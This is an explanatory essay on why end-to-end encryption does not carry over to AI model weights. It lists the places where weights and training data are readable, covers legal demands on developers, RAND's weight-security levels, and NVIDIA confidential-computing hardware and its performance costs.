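# Why End-to-End Encryption Does Not Carry Over to AI Model Weights

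## What end-to-end encryption promises and what running a model requires

End-to-end encryption is a way of sending messages through a company's servers so that only the people in the conversation can read them. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage use it by default. The company stores and forwards the messages as scrambled data, so it cannot produce the text of a conversation even when a court orders it to.

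A government may want a large AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, just as much as it wants private messages. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer might therefore want to be unable to hand over the weights, just as a messaging company that uses end-to-end encryption is unable to hand over readable messages. But the messaging company never has to read what it carries, while the developer's machines have to read the weights every time the model answers a question. Protected hardware, careful custody of keys and newer cryptography can bring the developer closer to this, but how close depends on whom it is trying to keep out.

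### How a messaging provider comes to hold nothing

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which is useless to anyone without the right key, a secret number. End-to-end encryption depends on where the keys are. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which users' devices create and store the secret keys and the platform never has them.

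Suppose Alice wants to write to Bob. Bob's phone has already generated a public key, which can only encrypt messages, and a secret key, which decrypts them, and has uploaded the public key to the provider. Alice's phone fetches that key, encrypts the message and sends the ciphertext to the provider, which passes it to Bob's phone to decrypt. Real protocols use these keys to agree on fresh ones that the phones keep replacing, but the provider still can't recover the message from the public keys and ciphertext it sees.

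For group chats, *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, goes further and assumes that the service delivering the messages is malicious. Even then, that service cannot add itself to a group or recover the group's key. The document does not extend this guarantee to the service that confirms which key belongs to whom. If that service gives Alice an eavesdropper's key and identifies it as Bob's, her phone will encrypt to the eavesdropper.

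Signal (2026) published a grand jury subpoena from Washington in which prosecutors listed 37 phone numbers and asked only when each user had opened the account and when the account had last connected. Seven of the accounts did not exist, Signal had nothing for the relevant period on 24, and it handed over what it had on the other six. In response to an earlier subpoena for a name, an address, correspondence, contacts, groups and calls, Signal (2021) provided only a few account timestamps. Encryption is only part of the reason Signal had so little to hand over. It hides what people write, but a provider could still record who writes to whom and when, and Signal chooses to keep almost none of that information.

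The provider's answer "we cannot" is true only of the system as it stands. The provider normally writes the app as well, and Knodel and colleagues point out that nothing in end-to-end encryption stops an app from sending a plaintext copy somewhere else. An ordinary user would be unlikely to notice. Outside experts examine popular apps and the provider has a reputation to lose, but these protections are weaker than encryption. A government that cannot get old messages from the provider may therefore still try to get it to change the app.

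End-to-end encryption depends on the provider being able to do its job without knowing the content. Moving a kilobyte from one phone to another takes the same work whatever it contains. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel et al., 2023), an expired IETF draft, builds its definition on this condition. Other systems may help carry a message between the ends, but confidentiality fails if any of them can decrypt it. Some apps show a preview of a web page when a user sends a link, and Knodel et al. note that this strictly speaking violates the guarantee if a third party processes the link to fetch the preview.

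Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an account of the system that runs larger models for iPhone users, explains that a service like iMessage can assure privacy largely because its design prevents the service from computing on users' data. A cloud model has to compute on that data, so complete end-to-end encryption "is not an option".

### What a multiplication needs

Apple's reasoning was about the user's question, but it also applies to the weights, because running a model consists mostly of multiplications of the form y = Wx. Here W is a table of weights, x is a list of numbers representing the input, and y is the result passed to the next layer of the model.

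```
W = | 2  1 |     x = | 4 |     y = | 2×4 + 1×5 | = | 13 |
    | 0  3 |         | 5 |         | 0×4 + 3×5 |   | 15 |
```

Suppose the developer hides W by adding a secret number to each weight: 100 and 37 in the top row, 201 and 58 in the bottom row. Those four numbers are the key, and the hidden table is 102, 38, 201, 61. A chip that multiplies the hidden table by x gets 598 and 1,109. It does the arithmetic correctly but uses the wrong weights, and it cannot detect the error.

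This cipher is simple enough that one can repair the result. Multiplying the key's own table by x gives 585 and 1,094, and subtracting these from 598 and 1,109 gives back 13 and 15. But a machine that makes this repair by itself needs the key, and a machine with both the key and the hidden table has W. Real ciphers do not allow this repair, because their output has no usable arithmetic relation to their input. Models also apply a step between multiplications that is not just addition and scaling, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and after that step a later subtraction no longer corrects the result. Hiding x instead of W fails for the same reasons. Knodel and colleagues make the more general point that a model that receives an encrypted message cannot produce a useful answer. This follows from the definition of secure encryption, since a useful answer would mean that the ciphertext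 was leaking information.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, also states that computation in real systems needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the best-known one, homomorphic encryption, not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of serving a model. Training needs more access than serving. It runs the same multiplications over the training data, which must also be readable, and repeatedly rewrites the weights.

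A second difference from messaging is that the developer is itself one of the ends, which better cryptography alone would not change. A messaging provider carries data between other people, who can hold the keys on their own phones. A model developer makes, stores and uses the weights itself, so there is no outside owner to hold the key. A court order for the weights is therefore more like an order to a Signal user to unlock her own phone than an order to Signal for her messages, and end-to-end encryption was never meant to protect users from orders directed at them.

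To reach Signal's position, a developer would have to lock itself out of its own model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may wish to isolate the weights from the start of training so that even the owner cannot directly access them. They are considering protection against theft, however, and it remains to be seen whether the same isolation would hold against an order.

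### Data at rest, in transit and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, divides data into three states: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use by a processor. Encryption is common for the first two states and much less common for data in use. A developer's weights pass through all three states. They are stored as a file on a disk, sent to a server, and loaded into the memory of an accelerator (a chip, usually a GPU, that does the arithmetic).

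Without special protection, whoever runs the machine can read data in the last state. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe prompts and weights as plaintext in the server's main memory and on the links between components. The operating system can read them, as can the hypervisor (the software that divides one server among several customers) or a person with physical access. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor of the remedy, confidential computing, which runs a program in hardware that hides the program's memory from the machine's operator, but their description of the unprotected case is uncontroversial. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, similarly calls the security of weights in accelerator memory "largely unaddressed".

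Encrypting the stored model file is easy and worth doing, but it is also where a comparison with messaging most easily misleads. A thief who takes the disk without the key cannot read the model. A government that can command the developer, however, can demand the key, which is typically 32 bytes (256 bits), instead of a file that may run to a terabyte. The developer cannot reply that the key is out of reach, because its servers need the key, or something that does the same job, whenever they load the model.

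OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts model weights with secrets that can stay offline. A root certificate key, on which trust in many websites may rest, can be permanently isolated from the Internet, and so can a cryptocurrency "cold wallet". OpenAI writes that weights are only files and that they "must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used".

The meaning of "end-to-end encryption" varies between products. Google Cloud's *Confidential Computing* uses the term for encryption of data in all three states: at rest, in transit and in use. That definition doesn't specify who holds the keys, so a company could meet it while holding every key itself, and could then comply with any order for them. In messaging, the term means that only the communicating users hold the keys, and this is the meaning that matters for a legal demand.

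### A running example

We can test designs against an invented developer whose model has one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, so the whole model is one terabyte. This size is realistic, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. The developer serves the model on 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and every server keeps a full copy in memory.

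The model fits on the server that Asad and Grunseid tested, which has eight Nvidia B200 GPUs with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or 1,464 gigabytes in all. Spread evenly, the weights take up 125 gigabytes on each GPU, which leaves about 460 gigabytes across the server for the working data of users' conversations.

On ordinary hardware, this developer has 1,000 readable copies of its weights at any moment, in addition to the stored file, whereas Signal has no readable copies of its users' messages. Anyone who wants the model needs only one readable copy of the weights. A server also needs the key each time it restarts and loads the file, so the key cannot be kept in a vault that two executives open twice a year.

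### Theft and compulsion

Most writing on the security of model weights is about theft. The firm's staff want to stop a thief, so he has to find a security flaw, a stolen password or an accomplice. But a government with authority over the firm can lawfully order the staff to log in, approve the request, sign the new software and deliver the disk. It may also be able to give orders to suppliers, such as the cloud company that owns the servers or the maker of the chips.

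Many good defences against thieves therefore do little against a legal order. OpenAI's list of measures includes access controls, round-the-clock monitoring and two-person rules, under which no employee can act alone. A two-person rule hinders one corrupt engineer, but an order addressed to the company applies to both people. Monitoring also does little, because the firm already knows about the order and the law may forbid it to tell anyone. The Washington subpoena to Signal came with a one-year gag order, which a court loosened only after the American Civil Liberties Union took up the matter.

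Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise a scale of five security levels for model weights from the research organisation RAND. The top two are for withstanding theft by attackers that range from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable nation-states. The top level measures resistance to break-ins by a foreign service, not protection from governments in general. A developer could reach that level and still have to comply with a warrant from its own government.

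A government that tries to compel a firm faces limits that a thief does not. It needs a legal basis, the firm can contest the order in court, and the order can't make people do something they are unable to do. Technical design affects the last limit because it helps determine what the firm's staff are able to do. But the government may respond by ordering the firm to develop an ability it lacks.

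### Six demands

If a design is supposed to leave a developer unable to comply with government demands, it has to be tested against more than a request for the weights file. Six demands cover the possibilities, leaving aside for now which governments have the power to make them.

1. **Hand over a copy.** The developer in the running example can copy the weights from storage or from any of its servers. The same demand can reach its training data.
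2. **Hand over a key.** This is what the demand for a copy turns into once the stored file is in encrypted form.
3. **Change the software.** A government could require a program that writes the weights out, or require the firm to approve one. It could also forbid a change that would shut it out. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* describes a secret British order of this kind, which told Apple to keep its ability to read iCloud accounts instead of leaving the keys on users' devices under its Advanced Data Protection feature. Even a well-protected system has someone who approves its software. In Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company stresses that its devices trust only software that Apple itself has approved, wherever the servers stand. That is reassuring about hackers, and it also identifies whom an order would have to address.
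4. **Preserve data.** An order to stop deleting matters to any design whose safety depends on erasure. Private Cloud Compute, for example, deletes a user's data once it has returned the answer.
5. **Run the model.** The government supplies the prompts and takes the answers, and the weights never leave the building. Messaging has no close counterpart, because a provider that relays ciphertext on request gives the government nothing it can read.
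6. **Retrain it.** The developer alters the weights for the government's purposes, for instance by training away the model's refusal to do certain tasks. Again no file changes hands.

A system that defeats one demand may not defeat another. If the developer destroys every copy of the key, it can no longer hand one over, but the weights already in its servers' memory stay readable until the servers restart, after which they cannot reload the model. Hardware that never lets the weights out would defeat a demand for a copy, but the model would still respond to any prompt the government sent. A proposed system therefore has to be checked against each of the six demands separately, to see whether the developer, any member of its staff or any of its suppliers could carry it out, alone or together.

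## Listing every place where weights and training data are readable

A demand for a copy succeeds if it reaches one readable copy that the developer forgot about. Anyone who claims that a developer cannot comply therefore has to start by listing every place where weights or training data exist in plaintext, and the people and services that can reach each one. Inventories are already ordinary security advice. According to the National Law Review, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, urges organisations to keep inventories that cover models, agents and programming interfaces. An inventory for a legal demand has to list individual copies, including temporary ones.

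The table lists where weights and training data are readable for the developer in the running example, which uses ordinary hardware and encrypts only what it stores on disk. The sizes of the weights follow from the model's one trillion parameters. The other entries are plausible assumptions and would differ between firms.

| Stage | What is readable | Where | For how long | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
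| Collecting and filtering data | 10 TB of text | Storage and ordinary servers | Months, often longer | Data engineers, reviewers, contractors |
| Pretraining | 16 TB of training state | Memory of the training cluster | Weeks to months | Training engineers, cluster administrators |
| Checkpoints | 12 TB each | Memory, while software saves or loads them | Minutes at a time, but the encrypted files may last years | Anyone whose job can obtain the key |
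| Fine-tuning | Up to 16 TB per run | Memory of a training cluster | Days to weeks, many times over | Researchers, cluster administrators |
| Evaluation | 1 to 2 TB per copy | Test servers | Days | Evaluators, interpretability researchers |
| Compression | 2 TB original, 1 TB result | A conversion server | Hours | Release engineers |
| Serving | 1,000 copies of 1 TB | Memory of every server | As long as the service runs | Operations staff, possibly a cloud company |

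### Training data

Before training, programs remove duplicates, spam and unwanted material from the data, which they can do only if the text is decrypted. Another program then splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words, about four for every three words) and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. Tokenized files count as plaintext because anyone with the list can turn the numbers back into text.

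People also read some of the data, even under very strict plans. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, would keep all outside data in a physically separate staging area while software screens it for content meant to corrupt a model. Human reviewers would then look at what the software flags, or at a sample of it.

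Much of the training data is not secret, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from aggregators. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes this practice and mentions a rumoured figure of more than 10 TB of data for OpenAI's GPT-4. A demand for the data matters most for the part that nobody else has, such as private collections, text written by contractors and, if the developer retains them for training, users' conversations. Retained conversations need at least two entries on the list, one for the service's own records and one for the training set, because deleting one copy does not delete the other.

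A model can run without its training data, so a developer could delete the conversations after training and truthfully say it no longer has them, which it cannot say of weights it still serves. An order to preserve data would prevent the deletion if it arrived first.

A government with the data, the training code and enough chips could also train a similar model itself, without obtaining the weights. The know-how this requires is hard to list. A follow-up report by RAND describes it as distributed across code, documentation, communications and human expertise.

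### Gradients and optimizer state

During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the machines hold much more than the weights. At each step, the model makes predictions about a batch of text, and software measures how wrong they were. It then computes each weight's gradient, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. A program called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a weight of 2.00, a gradient of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the simplest optimizer would set the new weight to 2.00 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95.

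Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are the optimizer state. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory, counted the bytes that Adam needs when training mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count. With one trillion parameters it comes to 16 TB:

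```
                                     per parameter    in total
16-bit weights                          2 bytes         2 TB
16-bit gradients                        2 bytes         2 TB
32-bit master copy of the weights       4 bytes         4 TB
Adam's two averages, 32-bit             8 bytes         8 TB

16 bytes        16 TB
```

The training state includes the master copy because many updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number. It therefore contains the model twice, in 6 of the 16 TB. The other 10 TB also belong on the list, although they are not weights. Someone who has the weights and Adam's averages can continue the training run from where it stopped. Someone who has an old copy of the full training state and every later gradient can repeat the optimizer's arithmetic and get the new weights, or very close to them.

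No single machine holds all 16 TB. At 183 GB per GPU, it would fill at least 88 GPUs, or eleven servers, and real training runs use far more for speed. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes the three stages of ZeRO. The first divides only the optimizer state among the devices, the second also divides the gradients, and the third also divides the weights. This saves memory but does not improve secrecy, because each piece is plaintext and the same administrators control all the machines.

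Not all of it has to be on GPUs. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes a method that keeps the master copy and Adam's averages, 12 of the 16 TB, in the servers' ordinary memory. A developer that used this method and protected only its GPUs would leave a complete, full-precision copy of the model unprotected.

### From checkpoints to serving

Machines fail during long training runs, so software regularly saves a checkpoint from which the run can resume. In the running example, a checkpoint needs to include the master copy of the weights and Adam's averages, which total 12 TB, because software can recompute the rest. Twenty checkpoints would take up 240 TB and contain twenty versions of the model. Encryption protects them on disk, but a training job must be able to load them, so anyone who can start such a job with their own code can in effect read them.

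Early checkpoints are usually weaker than the finished model, but a government might prefer one. After pretraining, developers generally train a model to refuse certain requests, so a checkpoint from before that step has few refusals to remove, though it would also be worse at following instructions. With that one file, the government could get much of what it would get from the sixth demand, retraining the model, without the developer having to train anything.

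Each round of fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a product, loads the weights into a training cluster again and produces a new version of them. Evaluation mostly requires only prompts and answers, so testers can usually use the same interface as customers. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, requires the weights themselves. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability and debugging gives its users full access to the weights.

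Before serving the model, the developer rounds the weights to fewer bits. The conversion server reads the 2 TB of 16-bit weights and writes 1 TB of one-byte weights, temporarily holding both. The original normally stays in storage for later fine-tuning. RAND notes that models rounded to 4 bits still perform decently. A 4-bit version of this model would take 500 GB, so a search for files the size of the released model would miss it.

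Serving then puts 1,000 TB of readable weights in memory, more than sixty times the whole training state. The list needs entries for each server's main memory and its GPUs. Some of these servers may belong to other companies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss deployment with cloud providers, at smaller sites near users and on customers' own premises, and a government could send each of those companies a separate order.

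### How RAND would shorten the list

RAND's five security levels consist largely of instructions for reducing the number of places on the list and the number of people with access to each. At level 2, staff may still make untracked copies if the firm either blocks copies that break its security rules or regularly searches for them. At level 3, the firm keeps the weights in a few central stores, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and researchers cannot make extra copies. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, at most 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies.

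RAND suggests that each approved researcher might be limited to taking out 1 GB of results a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would then need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to remove a 1 TB model. All 50 together would need 20 months, or ten for a 4-bit version, and a firm ordered to hand over the weights could use all 50 accounts. The firm would not need them, however, because RAND also allows authorised copies of the full weights, such as when setting up a new data center. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve such a copy, but like any two-person rule, this does not prevent the firm from complying with an order.

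At level 4, the weights may exist only in protected setups, ranging from a single device to a whole data center. In each setup, hardware caps total yearly output at a small share of the weights' size, such as 5 percent. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 characters of plain text a second. If the setup were one of the example's servers, all its users would have to share that output. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and whether they would leave enough output for legitimate use.

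RAND also calls for confidential computing at level 4, which means running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a chip or virtual machine. The TEE must resist physical attacks, which GPU versions did not do in 2024. The key to the weights must be created inside the TEE and stay there. The TEE must run only signed, audited code that outputs nothing but the model's answers.

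Level 5 has two storage options. One is a completely isolated network, with outgoing data limited to 50 GB a month. The other is a new device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without releasing it. The new device would hold the weights themselves and allow fine-tuning and inference but not export. RAND also forbids any backup method of recovering the keys, so losing a key means losing the data.

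The HSM-like device protects against a legal order much better than an isolated network does. Staff on an isolated network can still work with readable weights, and their employer can tell them to copy them. With the device, staff would have nothing to copy, which is close to Signal's position. But RAND knew of no existing implementation of the device, and it expected training to take place on an isolated network.

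### Keeping the weights from their own developer

Training is therefore the hardest item to remove from the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic briefly describe two ways to do it for models that need level 4 or 5.

One option is to harden the training machines as far as possible, encrypt the finished weights for use inside a TEE, and immediately destroy the unencrypted copies. This could work with today's training methods, but the developer has readable weights throughout the months of training, and a legal order that arrives during that time can cover them. An order to preserve data could also forbid the destruction. Even without one, the developer would have to destroy every checkpoint, fine-tuned version and test copy. It could show that it wiped the disks on its list, but it couldn't prove that the list was complete. Later fine-tuning would create readable weights again unless it also took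 place inside a TEE.

The other way is to train inside a TEE from the start and encrypt the weights there, so that no plaintext copy exists outside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the design of such training out of their paper. In the running example, the TEE would have to enclose all 16 TB of training state, the links between the training machines and the keys to every checkpoint. The weights would still be in plaintext inside the TEE, so the training machines would stay on the list of places where weights are readable. Training this way would change who can read them, which would depend on the hardware and on whoever approves the software.

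Thiergart and colleagues would also forbid researchers from programming interactively wherever software has direct access to the most sensitive weights, and would require staff to test and sign all code before it runs there. They would ban direct network links between such areas in different buildings and require staff to carry large transfers on encrypted physical media. They concede that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

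Developers have so far published only plans for level 5. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out design principles and does not claim that Anthropic trains or serves its models this way. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which is meant to let developers reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to. Its protected network has no outside connections, so it could cover training and internal use but not the 1,000 servers that answer the public in the running example. RAND called level 5 "currently not possible" in 2024, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach it. A developer that claims to have shut itself out of its weights is claiming something near this level, and it would need to show its own list of where its weights and training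 data are readable.

### How an incomplete list shows itself

The easiest way to check such a list is to compare it with what the developer does. Suppose the developer says its weights exist only inside protected servers that cannot export them. If it releases a fine-tuned version the next month, either those servers can also fine-tune or there is another copy. The same reasoning applies if it opens a new data center, publishes interpretability research or offers a smaller version of the model. If the service returns a day after every server has lost power, something outside those servers kept both the encrypted weights and a way to get the key. For each of these events, the developer should be able to name the copy that made it possible and the people who used it.

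Storage and network traffic records are another way to check the list. Twenty forgotten checkpoints take up 240 TB of paid storage, and loading 1,000 servers moves 1,000 TB out of wherever the weights are stored. Small copies, such as a 4-bit version on a test machine, are harder to find this way.

RAND warns that one additional, less secure copy is enough for theft even if the rest of the system is secure. It counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A government may be able to find a copy missing from the list without waiting for a leak, by questioning the engineers about how they fine-tuned the last version or asking the cloud company what is on its disks.

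## Running the model inside protected GPU hardware

In the running example, most of the readable copies of the weights are in the memory of the 1,000 servers that answer users. Confidential computing changes which hardware and programs can reach those copies, but it does not remove them. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* acknowledges that the model must still be decrypted in memory.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs and has extended it to two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) is the company's own account of the design. Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tested parts of it on the H100, a Hopper GPU, for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Most of the system is proprietary, so they modified the one open-source component, the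 driver's kernel module, and recorded what passed through it.

### From power-on to a loaded model

A GPU cannot provide this protection alone, because the program that serves the model runs on the server's CPU. That program runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the hypervisor cannot get. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The virtual machine treats every attached device, including the GPU, as untrusted by default, so it and the GPU must establish trust before any weights move between them.

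Protection begins with secure boot. When the GPU starts, small processors on the chip load their firmware one after another, and each piece runs only if NVIDIA has signed it. A signature doesn't show that the firmware is safe, because NVIDIA may have signed an old version before anyone found a flaw in it. The GPU therefore also records a measurement of what it loads, which is a hash that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes.

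During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each GPU's fuses, where neither the host nor any software can read it. The identity key signs a certificate for a second key, the attestation key, which the GPU uses to sign its reports.

Next, the driver in the virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU's firmware. The two use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them calculate the same secret without revealing it to an eavesdropper who reads their messages. They then use this secret to derive separate keys for commands, error messages and each channel that copies data. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100.

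The virtual machine then requests an attestation report from the GPU. The report contains 64 measurement records and is signed by the GPU. A verifier checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA's root certificate, that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them, and that the measurements match the values NVIDIA has published for that version of the firmware and driver. According to NVIDIA (2025), the driver does not accept work until the verification software, or the user, marks the GPU as ready. A GPU started in developer-tools mode fails the check.

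The GPU's attestation report covers its firmware and settings, so it does not identify the program that will use the weights. Evidence about the virtual machine comes from the CPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks both sets of evidence together, after which the developer can release the key to the weights into the virtual machine.

With the key, the virtual machine can decrypt the stored model file, but it still has to move the weights to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the CPU cannot write directly to the GPU's protected memory, so they pass data through a staging buffer (NVIDIA's term is "bounce buffer") in ordinary memory that the host can also read. The driver encrypts a block of weights with a session key and puts it in the buffer. The GPU copies the block, checks that nobody has altered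 it, and decrypts it into its protected memory. The driver and the GPU each keep a count that is used in the encryption, so the check fails if the host resends an old block.

The protected region takes up most of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues give the example of 90 percent, or 72 of the H100's 80 GB. The GPU blocks the host from accessing the region directly. Once a compute engine has used the region, the GPU also blocks that engine from accessing memory outside it, so results must leave through the copying hardware, which encrypts them. When the virtual machine shuts down, the system destroys the session keys and wipes the memory before anyone else can use the GPU.

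### What the outside tests found

Gu and colleagues tried to read the GPU's control registers from the host, as a malicious administrator might. Their program read all 4.2 million positions in the 16 MB window through which a host normally controls an H100. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero. But 1,042 positions returned some other value, and NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do. An auditor would want to know what those positions contain, though the result isn't evidence of a leak.

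They also found that the host could learn something about the traffic, though this did not expose the weights. The GPU and driver encrypt the contents of their commands but leave the headers in plaintext, and one field in a header can be enough to guess the type of command. Timing also reveals a little about the size of a transfer. In 4,394 recorded transfers between the driver and one of the GPU's processors, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

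These tests support NVIDIA's description of the main barriers on the H100, but they don't rule out flaws in those barriers. Gu and colleagues could not observe how some of the GPU's internal processors boot, and NVIDIA's public material is inconsistent about which of them produces the attestation report.

### Where the weights are still plaintext

| Place | Form of the weights |
|---|---|
| Disk, network and the host's ordinary memory | Ciphertext, under the developer's key |
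| Memory chips that hold the confidential virtual machine | Ciphertext, under a key inside the CPU |
| The CPU, and the program that loads the model | Plaintext during loading |
| Staging buffer | Ciphertext, under a session key |
| Protected GPU memory | Plaintext on the H100 |
| The GPU's caches, registers and arithmetic units | Plaintext |

The loading program deserves the most attention because it handles the whole model in plaintext and could write it to disk if its code included that instruction. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, says its product avoids this by decrypting weights only inside the GPU, so they never appear in the server's main memory. In the sequence NVIDIA describes, the key goes to the virtual machine, so a buyer should ask which component receives it in Corvex's version.

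Sources also disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. Corvex advertises "hardware-encrypted GPU memory" on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Nertney and Mandakolathur refer in passing to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". Gu and colleagues, however, say the H100 protects its memory only through access control. Its memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the connections inside.

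Gu and colleagues are more convincing about the H100. They explain the design choice, and their account fits with the wiping of memory between users. If the memory were encrypted, destroying the key would be enough, without wiping the memory.

How Blackwell protects GPU memory depends on the product. The RTX PRO 6000 uses memory chips outside the GPU, and NVIDIA says in its release notes that it encrypts the traffic to them. NVIDIA mentions no such encryption there for the B200, which has its memory in the package like the H100, so the B200 probably relies on access control too. For Rubin, NVIDIA promises on its product page to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean encryption or access control.

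Memory encryption would help against someone with a laboratory and physical possession of the GPU, but not against a program running inside the boundary, which gets plaintext whenever it reads the weights.

### How much fits inside one boundary

A large model needs several GPUs, so the protected boundary has to enclose all of them and the links between them. The three GPU generations differ most on this point.

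| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) | Rubin (NVL72 rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected domain | 1, or 8 in a special mode | Up to 8 | 72, with 36 CPUs |
| Links between those GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted staging buffer | The same, or encryption in the link itself with a compatible CPU | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access-controlled | Probably access-controlled | Protected by an unstated method |
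| Total GPU memory in the largest domain | 640 GB | 1,464 GB | 20,736 GB |

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine. To improve performance, NVIDIA left out encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so anyone able to tap those links could read what the GPUs send each other. During serving this is mostly intermediate results, but during training it may include gradients and the weights themselves. The mode also can't replace session keys while the virtual machine is running. The operator has to restart the virtual machine to get new ones, and it then needs the weights' decryption key again.

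The example's 1 TB model would not fit in the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s. It would need at least 13 H100s, and therefore more than one protected domain. A 4-bit version would take up 500 GB and fit on eight. On Blackwell, each of the developer's 1,000 servers could be its own protected domain, containing eight B200s and the complete model.

NVIDIA's documents conflict on when Blackwell began to support protected workloads across several GPUs. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink, while the driver's release notes from the same month allowed only one B200 per virtual machine and called that limit temporary. Most likely, the first document described what the hardware could do and the second what the software supported. Corvex (2026) announced in March that it had the eight-GPU system in production with encrypted links. NVIDIA's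 *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 of its confidential containers, which package such workloads for deployment, include the B200 with several GPUs, and the *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 add the newer B300. Anyone checking a developer's claim should therefore ask for the driver and firmware versions as well as the GPU model.

### Racks

The evidence is weaker for racks that combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPU. Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises confidential computing on one of these racks, the GB300 NVL72. In *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer asked whether all Grace-Blackwell chips lacked the feature and was told that only the small GB10 did. But NVIDIA's table comparing Grace with its successor, Vera, lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera.

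These statements may be compatible if the Blackwell GPU in the rack has the feature but the Grace CPU cannot provide the accompanying confidential virtual machine. In that case, the weights would be exposed in the CPU's memory while they load. NVIDIA's list of validated platforms for confidential containers includes no Grace-Blackwell rack, so a developer shouldn't rely on one unless NVIDIA names a supported configuration.

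Rubin is the first generation for which NVIDIA claims a trusted execution environment that covers a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes a briefing in which NVIDIA credits this to the Vera CPU. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

NVIDIA's product page lists Rubin as supported, but customers may have to wait. CoreWeave, which rents out NVIDIA hardware, says only that it "intends" to extend the feature to its Rubin systems. It would start with select bare-metal servers, which run a customer's software without a hypervisor. CoreWeave names a smaller Rubin system, the HGX Rubin NVL8, which is due on its cloud in the last quarter of 2026.

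### What protection costs when serving a model

NVIDIA advertises inference with confidential computing at "up to 98%" of normal speed. Its engineers tested a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, on a server with B300 GPUs. They ran it in a virtual machine with confidential computing off and then on, and changed nothing else. They used prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024 tokens, and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests.

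Throughput fell by between 1.0 and 7.5 percent, with an average loss of about 3.9 percent. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98 percent of normal speed. The average loss was 2.8 percent for longer prompts and 4.9 percent for short ones. To make up the overall average loss, the example's developer would need about 40 extra servers, or 320 GPUs. At the worst measured loss, it would need 81 extra servers.

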